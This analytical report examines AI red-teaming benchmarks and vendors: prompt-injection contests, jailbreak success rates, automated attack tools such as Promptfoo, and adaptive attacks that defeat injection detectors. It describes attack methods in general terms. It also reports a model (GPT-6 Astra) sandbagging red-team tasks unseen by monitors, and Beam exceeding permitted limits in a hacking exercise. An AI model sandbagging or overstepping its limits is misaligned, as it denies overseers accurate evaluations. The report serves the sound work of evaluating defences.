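The results of such a benchmark also depend on which models its attacks originally beat. Of the 2,679 attacks that Gray Swan kept from the later contest, only 44 came from breaking Claude Opus 4.5. Those 44 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus. Much of the test for a strong model therefore consists of attacks that beat weaker ones, and a low attack success rate on the whole set may hide a much higher rate on the attacks that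 a skilled opponent would choose.

Anthropic has made the most visible use of these benchmarks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that one strong attack from Gray Swan's test succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Some rival models reached 92%.

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. The same calculation for Opus 4.5, starting from 4.7%, predicts 38% after ten tries, which is close to the reported figure, and 99% after 100, which is far too high. The calculation probably fails at 100 because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others. A single-attempt average doesn't show this variation, so a buyer needs the success rate at several numbers of attempts.

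The system cards of 2026 report steady improvement on Gray Swan's tests. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for the previous Opus model to 2.0% for Opus 5. In a later card, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on the external benchmark. However, Anthropic assessed the gains of Claude Sonnet 5 partly with a new test.

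Attacks on Opus 5 also had a success rate of zero across the 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own browser test, which explains The Decoder's headline. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, the 95% interval for its failure rate would run up to 2.8%. They are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), found the prompt-injection results more exciting than any of the model's other scores and called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", making a vendor's test part of Anthropic's case to its customers.

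The developer also decides which results to emphasise. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticises the Mythos 5 card on this ground. It points out that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The record and the decline can both be real, because a model can do better on one benchmark and worse on other tests. Someone who read only the summary would not learn about the decline.

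Developers also differ in whether they use outside tests. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies and found that Anthropic cited ART and Shade for Opus 4.8, while OpenAI relied on an internal evaluation for GPT-5.5. Customers therefore can't compare the two models on a common score.

### What Gray Swan found in Beam

The *Beam Model Technical Report* of November 2026 includes unflattering results from a paid test. Reflection, which developed Beam, commissioned Gray Swan to attack the model with Shade. Beam is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a Gray Swan bug bounty in which Beam is a target.

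Shade made up to 200 attempts on each scenario. A program or a language model then graded each attempt, with the language model using a list of what a truly useful harmful answer would contain. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. Attempts rarely succeeded in any domain. Even so, at least one attempt succeeded in most scenarios involving cyberattacks, influence operations, general harmful content and prompt injection, and in fewer than half of those involving biology and chemistry.

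Reflection's own prompt-injection test produced much milder results. It used one fixed attack message, which succeeded in 3.1% of episodes on one set of tasks and 3.6% on another. After Reflection added a short instruction telling the agent to ignore commands in the material it reads, the rates fell to 0.3% and zero. Reflection states that the test measures resistance to one fixed attack, not to attackers who adapt. The contrast with Shade's results supports that warning and is a good argument for paying outside testers who will keep trying new attacks.

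Gray Swan tested 50 biological scenarios, but the breakdown by subject in the technical report adds up to 150, which makes it hard to tell what the 50 covered. In a separate test of whether Beam would take forbidden actions to finish a task, the model never leaked credentials to a fake website in five episodes, which is compatible with a true leak rate as high as 52%. When a hacking exercise could be completed only by going outside its permitted limits, Beam did so in four episodes out of five.

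Comparing models is also risky because Gray Swan trained its prompt-injection attacker against Claude models. The attacker may be less effective against models it wasn't trained on, so Beam might seem more resistant relative to Claude than it is.

A model's rank also depends on the kind of attack. In Reflection's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused or deflected 43.5% of harmful requests about biological weapons, compared with 83.3% for Beam. But DeepSeek V4 Pro did better on the first set of prompt-injection tasks, with an attack success rate of 0.9% compared with Beam's 3.1%. The ranking on a leaderboard that combined the two would depend on how its designers weighted leaked emails relative to dangerous answers.

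### Cisco and the 50 prompts

Cisco published its test of DeepSeek R1 at the height of public interest in the model. Researchers from Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought, and the University of Pennsylvania ran the test. They drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, and ran an automatic jailbreaking algorithm on each. Cisco counted an attack as successful if the algorithm found a jailbreak for the request. It used software to detect refusals and had people check the jailbreaks.

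All 50 succeeded on DeepSeek R1. According to SecurityWeek, the other models were Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rates for o1 and Claude come from Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*, the rate for Llama comes from Futurism, and the rate for GPT-4o comes from a reader's comment under Cisco's post. The counts and intervals in this table are calculated from those percentages.

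| Model | Successes out of 50 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 96% | 86–100% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 86% | 73–94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 36% | 23–51% |
| o1 | 13 | 26% | 15–40% |

Fifty prompts are enough to show that DeepSeek R1 was very weak against this attack, and clearly weaker than Claude or o1. If the attack's true success rate over all of HarmBench were 93% or lower, the chance of 50 successes in 50 trials would be at most about 2.5%. The sample is too small to separate DeepSeek R1 from Llama. They differ by two prompts, and a gap at least that large would appear about half the time if both models were equally weak.

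The intervals account only for sampling error, not for grading errors or the choice of attack. Cisco's post does not give the 50 prompts, the number of tries allowed for each, or how often the grader was wrong. A reader asked for a detailed procedure to reproduce the results and got no answer on the page. Cisco does say it set the models' randomness to zero, which makes the attacks easier to repeat.

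*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that many took their success criteria from earlier datasets or graders without stating them. It also ran eight graders on identical outputs. The choice of grader and pass mark changed the success rates and, in one comparison, changed which model looked more robust. The experiment covered only two open models and one set of English prompts, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen. A different grader could easily reverse the gap between DeepSeek and Llama, but it is very unlikely to reverse one as wide as that between DeepSeek and o1.

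How much a jailbreak success rate means also depends on whether the prompts ask for things a model should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the supposedly harmful questions in another large jailbreak study, which included requests for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten questions about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. HarmBench's prompts may well be better, but they need checking too.

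Cisco's comparison doesn't support its suggestion that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised the model's safety, because Llama 3.1, which came from one of the richest companies in the industry, failed almost as often. A simpler explanation, which one reader offered in a comment under Cisco's post, is that DeepSeek put little or no effort into making the model safe.

The press mostly repeated the 100% figure. Fortune (2025) reported that the model had failed every single test, and Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an 'F' in Safety From Researchers* called it the least secure mainstream model to be tested this way. Capacity Media repeated the theory about the training budget. Futurism was more careful and reported that Llama had done almost as badly, at 96%. The difference between the two scores was statistically meaningless, but it allowed journalists to write that the model had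 failed "every" test.

### GPT-5 and the models of 2026

NeuralTrust and SPLX, two smaller vendors of AI security products, made similar announcements about GPT-5 soon after OpenAI released it in August 2025. NeuralTrust described a jailbreak that led the model towards a forbidden answer by telling a story over several turns. A single working example gives no success rate, so it can't show whether GPT-5 was better or worse than other models. SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack prompts and found GPT-5 weaker than the older GPT-4o. Its sample was much larger than Cisco's, but sample size doesn't correct for a grader that treats the two models differently.

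Promptfoo, which makes an automated attack tool, later tested GPT-5.2. VentureBeat reports that the tool's jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% in multi-turn conversations, and presents this as evidence that defences degrade under sustained attack. That may be right, but repetition alone could produce the same rise. If each try had an independent 4.3% chance of success, an attacker making about 35 tries would have a 78.5% chance of succeeding at least once. Isolating the effect of longer conversations requires comparing single-turn and multi-turn attacks with the same number of tries.

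Cisco has since become more critical of simple success rates. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report on closed models, Conley and Chang (2026) tested the same models with single prompts and with longer conversations, and the two methods ranked them differently. They conclude that single-prompt success rates may be an insufficient basis for security decisions. The report still has a subtitle written for headlines, which says that frontier models "collapse" under pressure.

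Another vendor, Reco, compared Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 and found nearly identical safety scores. But Reco reports that Fable returned an empty response 61% of the time, against 1% for Opus, which explained its refusals. A grader that checks only for harm would score an empty response and an explained refusal the same. Reflection found a similar problem in its prompt-injection tests, where one model had a low attack success rate partly because it completed few tasks of any kind. Attack results are much more informative alongside a measure of how much useful work the model still does.

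Test conditions can also affect the results. In a post on the Opus 5 system card, NeuralTrust points out that the model's safety scores are consistently better with the instructions Anthropic adds on its own website than through the bare API. A vendor who tests through the API will therefore find more failures than website users would encounter, but those failures are the relevant ones for a business that builds on the API.

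### Arguments for and against publication

Publishing jailbreak results lets outsiders check them. HarmBench is public, anyone can download DeepSeek R1, and Cisco put the cost of its assessment at under $50, so a sceptic could run a similar test in an afternoon. Published results also help buyers who cannot afford to commission their own tests. CAISI, the American government institute that worked on Gray Swan's contests, sees competitions as a unique way to assess how AI systems withstand adversarial pressure. This seems right, since few tests that a company runs alone will draw on hundreds of outsiders with different ideas.

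It is less certain whether publicity makes developers improve. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026, and *Security Stress Test* reports that low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. These results make it more likely that Cisco had found a real weakness in DeepSeek's approach, and suggest that the bad press did little to fix it. Anthropic's scores on Gray Swan's benchmark did improve from one release to the next, but its customers may have mattered more than the publicity, because it sells agents to businesses, which want to prevent prompt injection.

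The main argument against relying on such reports is that a vendor can test many models with many attacks and announce only the most dramatic result. If 20 models each had a true attack success rate of 90%, the chance that a given model would fail all 50 prompts is about 0.5%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 would is nearly 10%. The interval for DeepSeek R1 is valid only if Cisco would have published any result it found. Such selection is unlikely to account for a result that extreme, particularly after FAR.AI's test of a later model, but it could easily account for a smaller gap between two products.

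Cisco has a clear sales motive. In its post, it recommends that businesses use third-party guardrails and says that the test used a method similar to the one in AI Defense, a Cisco product. Cisco's vice-president for AI software products then discussed the business risks with the press. Gray Swan benefits from its contests differently, because the attacks that entrants submit help to train Shade. Dziemian (2026) presented the contest's results on Gray Swan's website in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, a title that could also serve to advertise a guardrail. The format has attracted other firms, including CrowdStrike, whose *Agents of Chaos* (2026) announced an attack game with a $100,000 prize pool.

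Cisco's central finding was probably correct despite its sales motive, but such motives affect which results reach the public. Cisco chose its own target and was free to publish embarrassing results. When a developer commissions a test, the results usually appear in its own system card, where it chooses what to emphasize. Gray Swan avoids part of this problem in its contests by publishing the attack success rate for every model in the main rounds, including models from companies that helped with the design. In 2025 those companies had also put up prize money, and entrants broke all of their models.

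## Promptfoo: an automated testing tool bought by OpenAI

Promptfoo makes the automated attack tool used to measure the 78.5% jailbreak rate for GPT-5.2 in long conversations. In March 2026 it joined OpenAI, which developed GPT-5.2. Businesses also use the tool to compare OpenAI's models with its rivals', so OpenAI has a commercial interest in the results.

Ian Webster wrote the first version of Promptfoo in his spare time while leading a team at the chat platform Discord. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, he had found that ordinary security scanners could not test for prompt injection or for chatbots making unauthorized promises to customers. He and Michael D'Angelo launched the company in 2024. The basic software is free and open source. Sacra, an investment-research firm, says businesses pay for shared dashboards, support and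 more than the 10,000 free monthly requests to the systems they test.

Most users of such a tool run it on their own products, so the only outside influence on the result is the software, through the attacks it tries and how it grades the replies.

### Testing a shop's chatbot, step by step

Suppose an online shop has a chatbot that lets logged-in customers ask about their own orders but must never reveal anyone else's.

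The shop's developer first describes what the chatbot is for, who uses it, and what those users may and may not see. The tool uses this description to write relevant attacks and later to judge the replies. The developer also specifies how to reach the chatbot, for example through its web interface.

The shop next chooses plugins, each of which generates attacks for one kind of weakness. Sacra counts 134 plugins. The shop might pick four from the list in Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*: unauthorised access to data, personal information obtained by deception, leaks between one customer's session and another's, and commitments the shop has not approved. Each plugin generates five tests by default, for a total of 20. One test might be a question about someone else's order number. Another might be a message from someone who claims to be a customer's husband and wants to know when her parcel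 will arrive.

Strategies then vary how the tool delivers each test. Some only re-encode the text, while others use an AI attacker that rewrites the request or carries on a conversation. The default settings keep the original tests and add two jailbreak strategies, so if each strategy produces one variant of every test, the 20 tests become 60. Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes adaptive attacks as a loop in which the tool sends an attack, evaluates the reply and uses it to write the next attack, until it finds a weakness or reaches a maximum number of attempts.

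A language model grades the replies against the developer's description. The default grader is GPT-5, according to Promptfoo's *About the Grader*, but users can choose another. The report gives the type and severity of each weakness, the attack that exposed it and a suggested fix. The developer can save the settings in a file and repeat the scan before every release, which would be too expensive with human experts.

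### Where errors enter

The tool can't find a weakness that none of its tests touch. For example, the shop might let gift recipients ask about delivery, and the chatbot might then treat them as the buyer and show them the buyer's other purchases. If the description doesn't mention gifts, the plugins will probably never test for this. The developer can add custom tests, but only after thinking of the problem. Five tests are also few. An attack that works one time in ten has a 59% chance of failing in all five independent tries. The tests are in English by default, so a shop with Polish customers has to change the setting.

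The model that writes the attacks may also be bad at it. Promptfoo acknowledges that the generators on its servers write much better attacks than the models people run on their own computers. Even a capable model might hold back. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks such as red teaming and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. An attack generator that did this would make the tested system look safer than it is.

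Grading errors can go in either direction, as three invented replies from the shop's chatbot illustrate.

| Reply | Is it a leak? | Possible grading error |
|---|---|---|
| Gives another customer's address | Yes | Passes it, taking the address for the user's own |
| Declines to discuss the order but mentions that it arrived on Tuesday | Yes | Passes it because it looks like a refusal |
| Describes an order that doesn't exist | No, the chatbot made it up | Fails it as a real leak |

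The grader can't settle the first and third cases from the text alone, because that would require checking the shop's database. Promptfoo attributes many wrong verdicts to graders having too little information about the system, and advises users to write a fuller description. Users can also supply examples, give instructions that override the normal criteria, and change individual verdicts by hand. These options are useful because the shop knows its own rules best, but they also allow it to turn failures into passes, so a regulator or business partner who receives the report should also ask for the original verdicts.

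Another problem arises when the generator and grader miss the same kinds of failure. In one Promptfoo configuration, a single setting assigns both jobs to the same model. If that model treats delivery dates as harmless, it will rarely write an attack to obtain one, and it will pass a reply that reveals one. A developer who noticed the gap and wrote the missing attacks by hand would still see no failures in the report, because the grader would pass those replies too. Using a different model as grader helps, as does having people check a sample of its verdicts, including the passes.

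### Dreadnode's comparison of automated and manual attacks

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), published by the security company Dreadnode, compares automated and manual attacks. It covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, Dreadnode's free practice site, between February 2024 and March 2025. In the site's 30 challenges, users typically try to get hidden information out of a protected language model. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%.

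Those percentages count each person's work on each challenge as one case, however many attempts it took. Only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded. Automation was used in just 347 cases, compared with roughly 6,300 that were entirely manual. The automated group includes people who combined scripts with manual attacks, who succeeded in 63.1% of cases. People who used only scripts succeeded in 76.9%.

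Mulla and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a combination may work best, with people finding promising ideas and software trying variations on them. This is plausible, but their results don't show it. The mixed group may have done worse because many of its members wrote a script only after failing to solve a hard challenge by hand.

Much of the gap in success rates between automated and manual attacks could come from persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual sessions. The first labelling step classed sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so anyone who gave up after three tries lowered the manual success rate. People who can write attack scripts probably also have more experience than the average user, and 41% of all users never solved a challenge.

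Mulla and colleagues admit that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated, and that people are more likely to automate when a challenge is hard. This second bias also affects their finding that successful manual attacks were faster, since people have little reason to write a script for a challenge they can solve quickly by hand. They report that manual solutions were 5.2 times as fast, but their medians of 1.5 minutes for manual solutions and 11.6 minutes for automated ones imply a factor of nearly eight.

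In the study, one script got protected data out of a chatbot on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have stopped. But the study can't show whether a commercial tool finds more weaknesses than paid experts, because it compared scripts written by the site's users with the efforts of other users, many of them casual. A fair test would assign the same systems at random to experts and to a tool, give both the same budget, and count the distinct weaknesses each found. Success on Crucible is also unusually easy to grade, because the site can verify whether the user has found the secret. In the shop's case, people would have to check many of the verdicts, which would reduce the savings from automation. Dreadnode ran the platform and wrote the study, and the study's conclusion favours the sort of testing that security vendors sell.

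### What OpenAI bought and promised

OpenAI (2026) announced its purchase of Promptfoo on 9 March. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its month-old platform for businesses that run AI agents as "coworkers". OpenAI's stated reason was that companies giving agents real work need to test the agents' behaviour, find risks before deployment and keep records for oversight. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reports that the two companies did not disclose the terms. According to Sacra, Promptfoo was valued at about $85.5 million in its last funding round, in July 2025.

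In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo report that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, that 130,000 used it each month, and that teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 (more than 125 companies) relied on it. These are impressive numbers for a company of 23 people. Eight months earlier, Promptfoo had claimed just over 30 Fortune 500 companies, but that figure covered companies running its enterprise platform, and the later one may include teams that use the free version. The two figures therefore don't show that the number of paying customers quadrupled.

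Both companies promised to keep developing the open-source project. The founders added that it would continue to support a range of models and providers. The Next Web reports that OpenAI pledged to keep the current licence.

The evidence since then mostly fits those promises. Promptfoo still uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code, and its project page still advertises side-by-side comparisons of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, lists a release on 28 May 2026 and further code changes on 7 June. The documentation gives Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as an example of an alternative grader.

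OpenAI has also made its own customers more dependent on Promptfoo. On 3 June, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down Evals, its product for testing models, and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement. It warned users to validate any grader they rebuilt in Promptfoo before relying on it. Evals is scheduled to close on 30 November (OpenAI, *Deprecations*). Evals could also test other companies' models, so OpenAI customers who used it to compare models from different companies now have to move those comparisons elsewhere.

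Enterprises can also buy a managed service, OpenAI Red Teaming. OpenAI's *Red teaming* tells customers not to use the service to analyse or report vulnerabilities in third-party code without OpenAI's written permission. The free tool's licence has no such condition. OpenAI could keep its promise about the licence but put its best new attacks only into the paid service, which would gradually make the free version less useful.

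### Neutrality between rival models

Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* argues that the main risk is to buyers' trust. Promptfoo still works with models from Anthropic, Google, Amazon and others, but a business that uses several suppliers may prefer a testing tool that none of them owns. Sacra expects some demand to move to competitors such as SPLX and Protect AI, although a large security company owns Protect AI.

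An owner could favour its own models by developing stronger attacks against rival models, grading its own more leniently or adding support for new rival models late. This could happen without dishonesty, because engineers at OpenAI will hear first about problems that affect OpenAI's customers and may fix those first.

The purchase also affects who receives the test data. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* explains that users who haven't connected their own suitable model account send the attacks and the tested system's replies to Promptfoo's servers for grading. A business that tests a Claude-based chatbot this way shows an OpenAI-owned service which attacks work against a competitor's model and which don't. Users can avoid this by choosing another grader, and many large companies presumably will.

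Defenders of the purchase can reply that anyone can inspect the open code for bias, and that users could copy it and develop it without OpenAI if the company broke its promises. The code already has almost 2,000 copies on GitHub, though such copies are usually personal ones that nobody maintains. OpenAI still has a reason to behave well, because someone might build a serious rival version and because a tool known to be biased would be worth much less to the company.

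This is a strong reply, but much of the attack writing happens outside the open code. Many plugins run only on Promptfoo's servers, including those for harmful content, insurance, online shops and unauthorised access to data. Both default jailbreak strategies also run only there. The shop's test for the weakness it fears most depends on a generator that outsiders can't inspect or copy. Anyone making a rival version would have to rebuild all of these plugins and strategies. Users can still read the attacks and the replies, so they can look for bias in the tool's output.

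The easiest sign to check is how soon Promptfoo supports new models. Its *Release Notes* for November 2025, before the purchase, list support for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in the same month. If support for rivals' new models now regularly came weeks later than support for OpenAI's, that would suggest at least neglect.

Detecting bias in the grader would require a controlled test. Researchers could collect 200 replies from a GPT-based chatbot and 200 from a Claude-based one, remove anything that identifies the model, and have people check each reply for leaks. Suppose people find 40 leaks in each set, while the tool's grader catches 28 of the GPT leaks and 36 of the Claude leaks and raises no false alarms. The tool would report leak rates of 14% and 18%, although both chatbots leaked equally often. A gap of that size could arise by chance in a single sample, but the same gap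 across several samples would be strong evidence of bias.

Biased attacks are harder to detect. Researchers would have to run attacks that the tool generated before March 2026 and newer ones on the same fixed versions of several companies' models. It would be suspicious if the newer attacks were more effective mainly against OpenAI's rivals. The comparison depends on someone having saved the old attacks, because an old version of the software, if reinstalled, would presumably call today's servers. Companies also withdraw old models, and OpenAI will remove the August 2025 version of GPT-5 from its API on 11 December 2026. If the default grader still uses that version, it will have to change, and a user's scores from before and after the change won't be strictly comparable.

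Promptfoo's results could also be biased against OpenAI, because a GPT model may be especially good at finding the weaknesses of other GPT models. Similarly, Gray Swan trained its attacker on Claude, so it may be less effective against Beam. Nobody seems to have published a test that would settle whether Promptfoo is biased, so for now the case against its neutrality rests on OpenAI's incentives.

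### The alternatives from NVIDIA and Microsoft

Buyers who distrust OpenAI can use other free tools, but the two best known also come from large companies with interests in AI. NVIDIA, which sells chips to most of the industry, maintains garak. Sacra calls garak the most important open-source substitute for Promptfoo and notes that NVIDIA's documentation for its guardrail software includes scanning for weaknesses with it. Microsoft, which wrote PyRIT, sells access to models from several developers and is a major shareholder in OpenAI. Unlike these two companies, Promptfoo gave up its independence, after attracting many of its users as a neutral start-up.

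Running two of these tools on the same system is sensible, but the second check is less independent than it seems. Promptfoo already includes attack methods from Microsoft and Meta, and tools that draw on the same published research are likely to miss some of the same weaknesses. A human tester's time is probably best used on the cases where the tools disagree.

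## Protect AI: one company selling both the attack test and the guardrail

SPLX and Protect AI could gain from doubts about Promptfoo's neutrality, but both belong to large security companies that have a different conflict of interest from OpenAI's. These companies earn more when a test finds problems that their guardrails can block, and when those guardrails then seem to work.

### How the attack tool joined the platform

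Protect AI started in Seattle in 2022 and helped companies monitor the components of their machine-learning systems, according to GeekWire. Techzine's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Protect AI for more than $500 million* describes one of its products, Recon, as a tool that tests new AI applications for vulnerabilities. Investors valued the company at $400 million in August 2024, SecurityWeek reports.

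Palo Alto Networks, one of the largest cybersecurity companies, announced on 28 April 2025 that it would buy Protect AI, and completed the purchase on 22 July. It paid $634.5 million, almost all in cash, according to its annual report. It assigned $70 million of that to Protect AI's technology and $515.8 million to goodwill, the part of a price that exceeds the value of the assets a buyer can identify. Palo Alto attributes the goodwill mainly to Protect AI's staff and to the benefits it expects from building the technology into its own platforms. Goodwill is often the largest item when a big company buys a start-up, but this explanation suggests that Palo Alto valued the attack tool more as part of a platform than as a separate product.

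When Palo Alto Networks (2025) introduced the platform, Prisma AIRS, in April 2025, it already planned to add Protect AI. After completing the deal, Palo Alto Networks (2025) said the combined product would cover AI red teaming, runtime protection, and checks on models and agents. Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2025) for October lists the automated attack tool, which is presumably based on Recon. The tool can send attacks from a private library, use an AI attacker that adapts to the replies, or run attacks the customer has written. It then gives the tested system a risk score from 0 to 100.

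Palo Alto Networks reported in its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that Prisma AIRS had more than 800 customers and over $100 million in annual recurring revenue within four quarters of general release, or roughly $125,000 per customer. Alice took eight years to approach the same revenue total from all its products. Most of the largest Prisma AIRS deals included several modules, and the revenue figure covers all of them, so it doesn't show how much customers spend on red teaming.

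### The wider run of purchases

Other security companies made similar purchases between August 2024 and November 2025.

| Buyer | Firm bought | Announced | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | August 2024 | About $500 million (estimate) |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | April 2025 | $634.5 million |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | August 2025 | About $250 million |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | September 2025 | $180 million |
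| Check Point | Lakera | September 2025 | About $300 million |
| Zscaler | SPLX | November 2025 | Not disclosed |

The prices, except Protect AI's, come from Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*. Forrester, a research firm, counts eight purchases in 18 months, worth more than $2.0 billion in total. The values it lists add up to about $2.5 billion, though several are estimates. Its count includes three deals not in the table and leaves out SPLX.

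Forrester's total is a poor measure of what red teaming is worth because it counts purchases of AI security firms in general. Forrester describes Lakera as a source of guardrails and Prompt Security as a way to monitor how staff use AI. It also suggests that large security companies bought such firms partly to avoid being the only one with nothing to offer on AI.

The purchases still leave buyers with fewer testers that don't also sell a larger product. Robust Intelligence staff ran Cisco's DeepSeek test, and SPLX published its GPT-5 results before Zscaler bought it. SentinelOne, which also holds a stake in Alice, has an interest in two of the remaining vendors on a typical shortlist.

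### Finding mainly what the product can fix

A company that sells guardrails might write mostly the kinds of attacks its filters block. Engineers who have spent a year building a filter for toxic language, for instance, know many ways to test for it. If this bias exists, most findings in the company's reports will match a guardrail setting, and few will involve permissions or business rules.

A guardrail may recognise and block hidden instructions telling the insurer's claims assistant to approve a false claim. The insurer could also require a person's consent before the assistant approves a payment. This would prevent the fraud even when the guardrail misses the attack, but the guardrail seller earns nothing from that change.

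According to Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming*, the company's red-teaming reports have, since January 2026, matched each risk category to settings in its own guardrails, such as prompt-injection protection for security flaws or content moderation for safety failures. A customer who has bought only the test therefore receives reasons to buy the guardrails as well. Cisco did something similar in public when it followed its DeepSeek results with advice to use third-party guardrails.

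However, Palo Alto's reports also recommend other measures, ranked by effectiveness and feasibility. Customers who suspect gaps in the attack library can add their own attacks. The company openly uses its tests to promote guardrails, but the evidence does not show that it skews the findings. Researchers could check for a skew by testing the same system twice, once with Palo Alto's tool and once through a firm that sells no guardrail, and comparing the share of serious findings that a filter could block. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

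### Grading a guardrail on the seller's own attacks

There is much better evidence about sellers that test their own guardrails. A guardrail may do very well on attacks its maker collected but much worse against people who study it and adapt.

In 2024 Protect AI released a free detector, a small model that labels text as harmless or as a prompt injection. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* reports a test on 20,000 prompts from datasets that were not used in training. The detector caught 99.74% of the injections, 91.59% of its alarms were correct, and its overall accuracy was 95.25%. These figures imply that about half the prompts were attacks and that the detector flagged about 9% of the harmless ones. Attacks are much rarer in real use. If one message in 1,000 were an attack, the same error rates would produce more than 90 false alarms for every attack caught.

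The detector did far worse against attackers who adapted. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested it along with 11 other published defences. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and several other organisations. The defences included carefully worded instructions, extra training on known attacks, filters, and checks meant to be hidden from attackers. For most of them, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero.

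The researchers attacked each defence with adaptive software, choosing the method they thought most likely to work. They also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked AI agents by hand. The software's attack success rate was above 90% for most of the defences. Among the four filters, the rate was above 90% for Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% for PIGuard. In the 29 scenarios that both the software and the contestants attacked, the software succeeded in 69% and the contestants together succeeded in all of them.

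These are rates per task, not per attempt. The software also saw each filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt, which real attackers often can't see. A rate above 90% therefore doesn't mean nine in ten ordinary attacks would get through. Nasr and colleagues themselves describe filters as useful against unsophisticated attackers.

The contest gives a rough idea of how much the detector helped. Entrants attacked one travel-booking task with and without it. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in reasoning mode, 12.8% of submissions succeeded without the detector and 32.5% with it. On GPT-5, the rate rounded to zero in both cases. The detector probably didn't make Gemini easier to attack, and the difference may reflect who tried which version and how much practice they had. But on this task, the choice of model mattered more than whether the detector was used.

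Nasr and colleagues tested the free 2024 detector, not Prisma AIRS. Protect AI does not state in its model card whether any paid product used the detector, and Palo Alto has had more than a year since the purchase to build something better. The result is therefore weak evidence about what Palo Alto's customers get today, but stronger evidence about the method of testing, because the detector caught nearly every attack in Protect AI's own test and failed against most determined attacks in the test by Nasr and colleagues. Paid products can fail too, since Google's own researchers helped break Model Armor, a proprietary Google product.

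Tests of current guardrails from 2026 mostly come from competitors. NeuralTrust reports that its jailbreak detector caught 92% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. At matched false-alarm rates, it beat Amazon's guardrail by 18 percentage points and Microsoft's by 59. GuardionAI, another seller, also ranks its own product first in an undated *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*. In that test, Microsoft's guardrail caught 27.9% of attacks and Amazon's 5.7%, so the two sets of results rank Microsoft and Amazon in opposite order. This may be because the sellers tested different kinds of attack, but the results still give buyers little help in choosing between guardrails.

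GuardionAI's ranking also depends on its choice of score, F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. GuardionAI's own guardrail raised false alarms on 16.3% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.3% for Amazon's. A business that can't accept blocking about one harmless customer message in six might prefer any of the lower-ranked products.

In *When Model Guardrails Break*, Suisa and Oxenberg (2026) of Lasso Security tested AprielGuard, an open-source guardrail from ServiceNow, and 42% of their 1,500 attacks got past it. Lasso is also a security vendor, so it has the opposite incentive, to make another company's guardrail look weak.

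Firms with less at stake have also compared guardrails. TrueFoundry's *Benchmarking LLM Guardrail Providers* includes Palo Alto's Prisma and uses 400 samples for each task. Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* uses prompts from public datasets, and two-thirds of the prompts are harmless. Such comparisons are useful for measuring false alarms, but prepared prompts cannot measure how well a guardrail blocks an attacker who adapts to it. No outside test with an adaptive attacker seems to be public for the current Prisma AIRS guardrail.

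### Keeping quiet about weaknesses no product repairs

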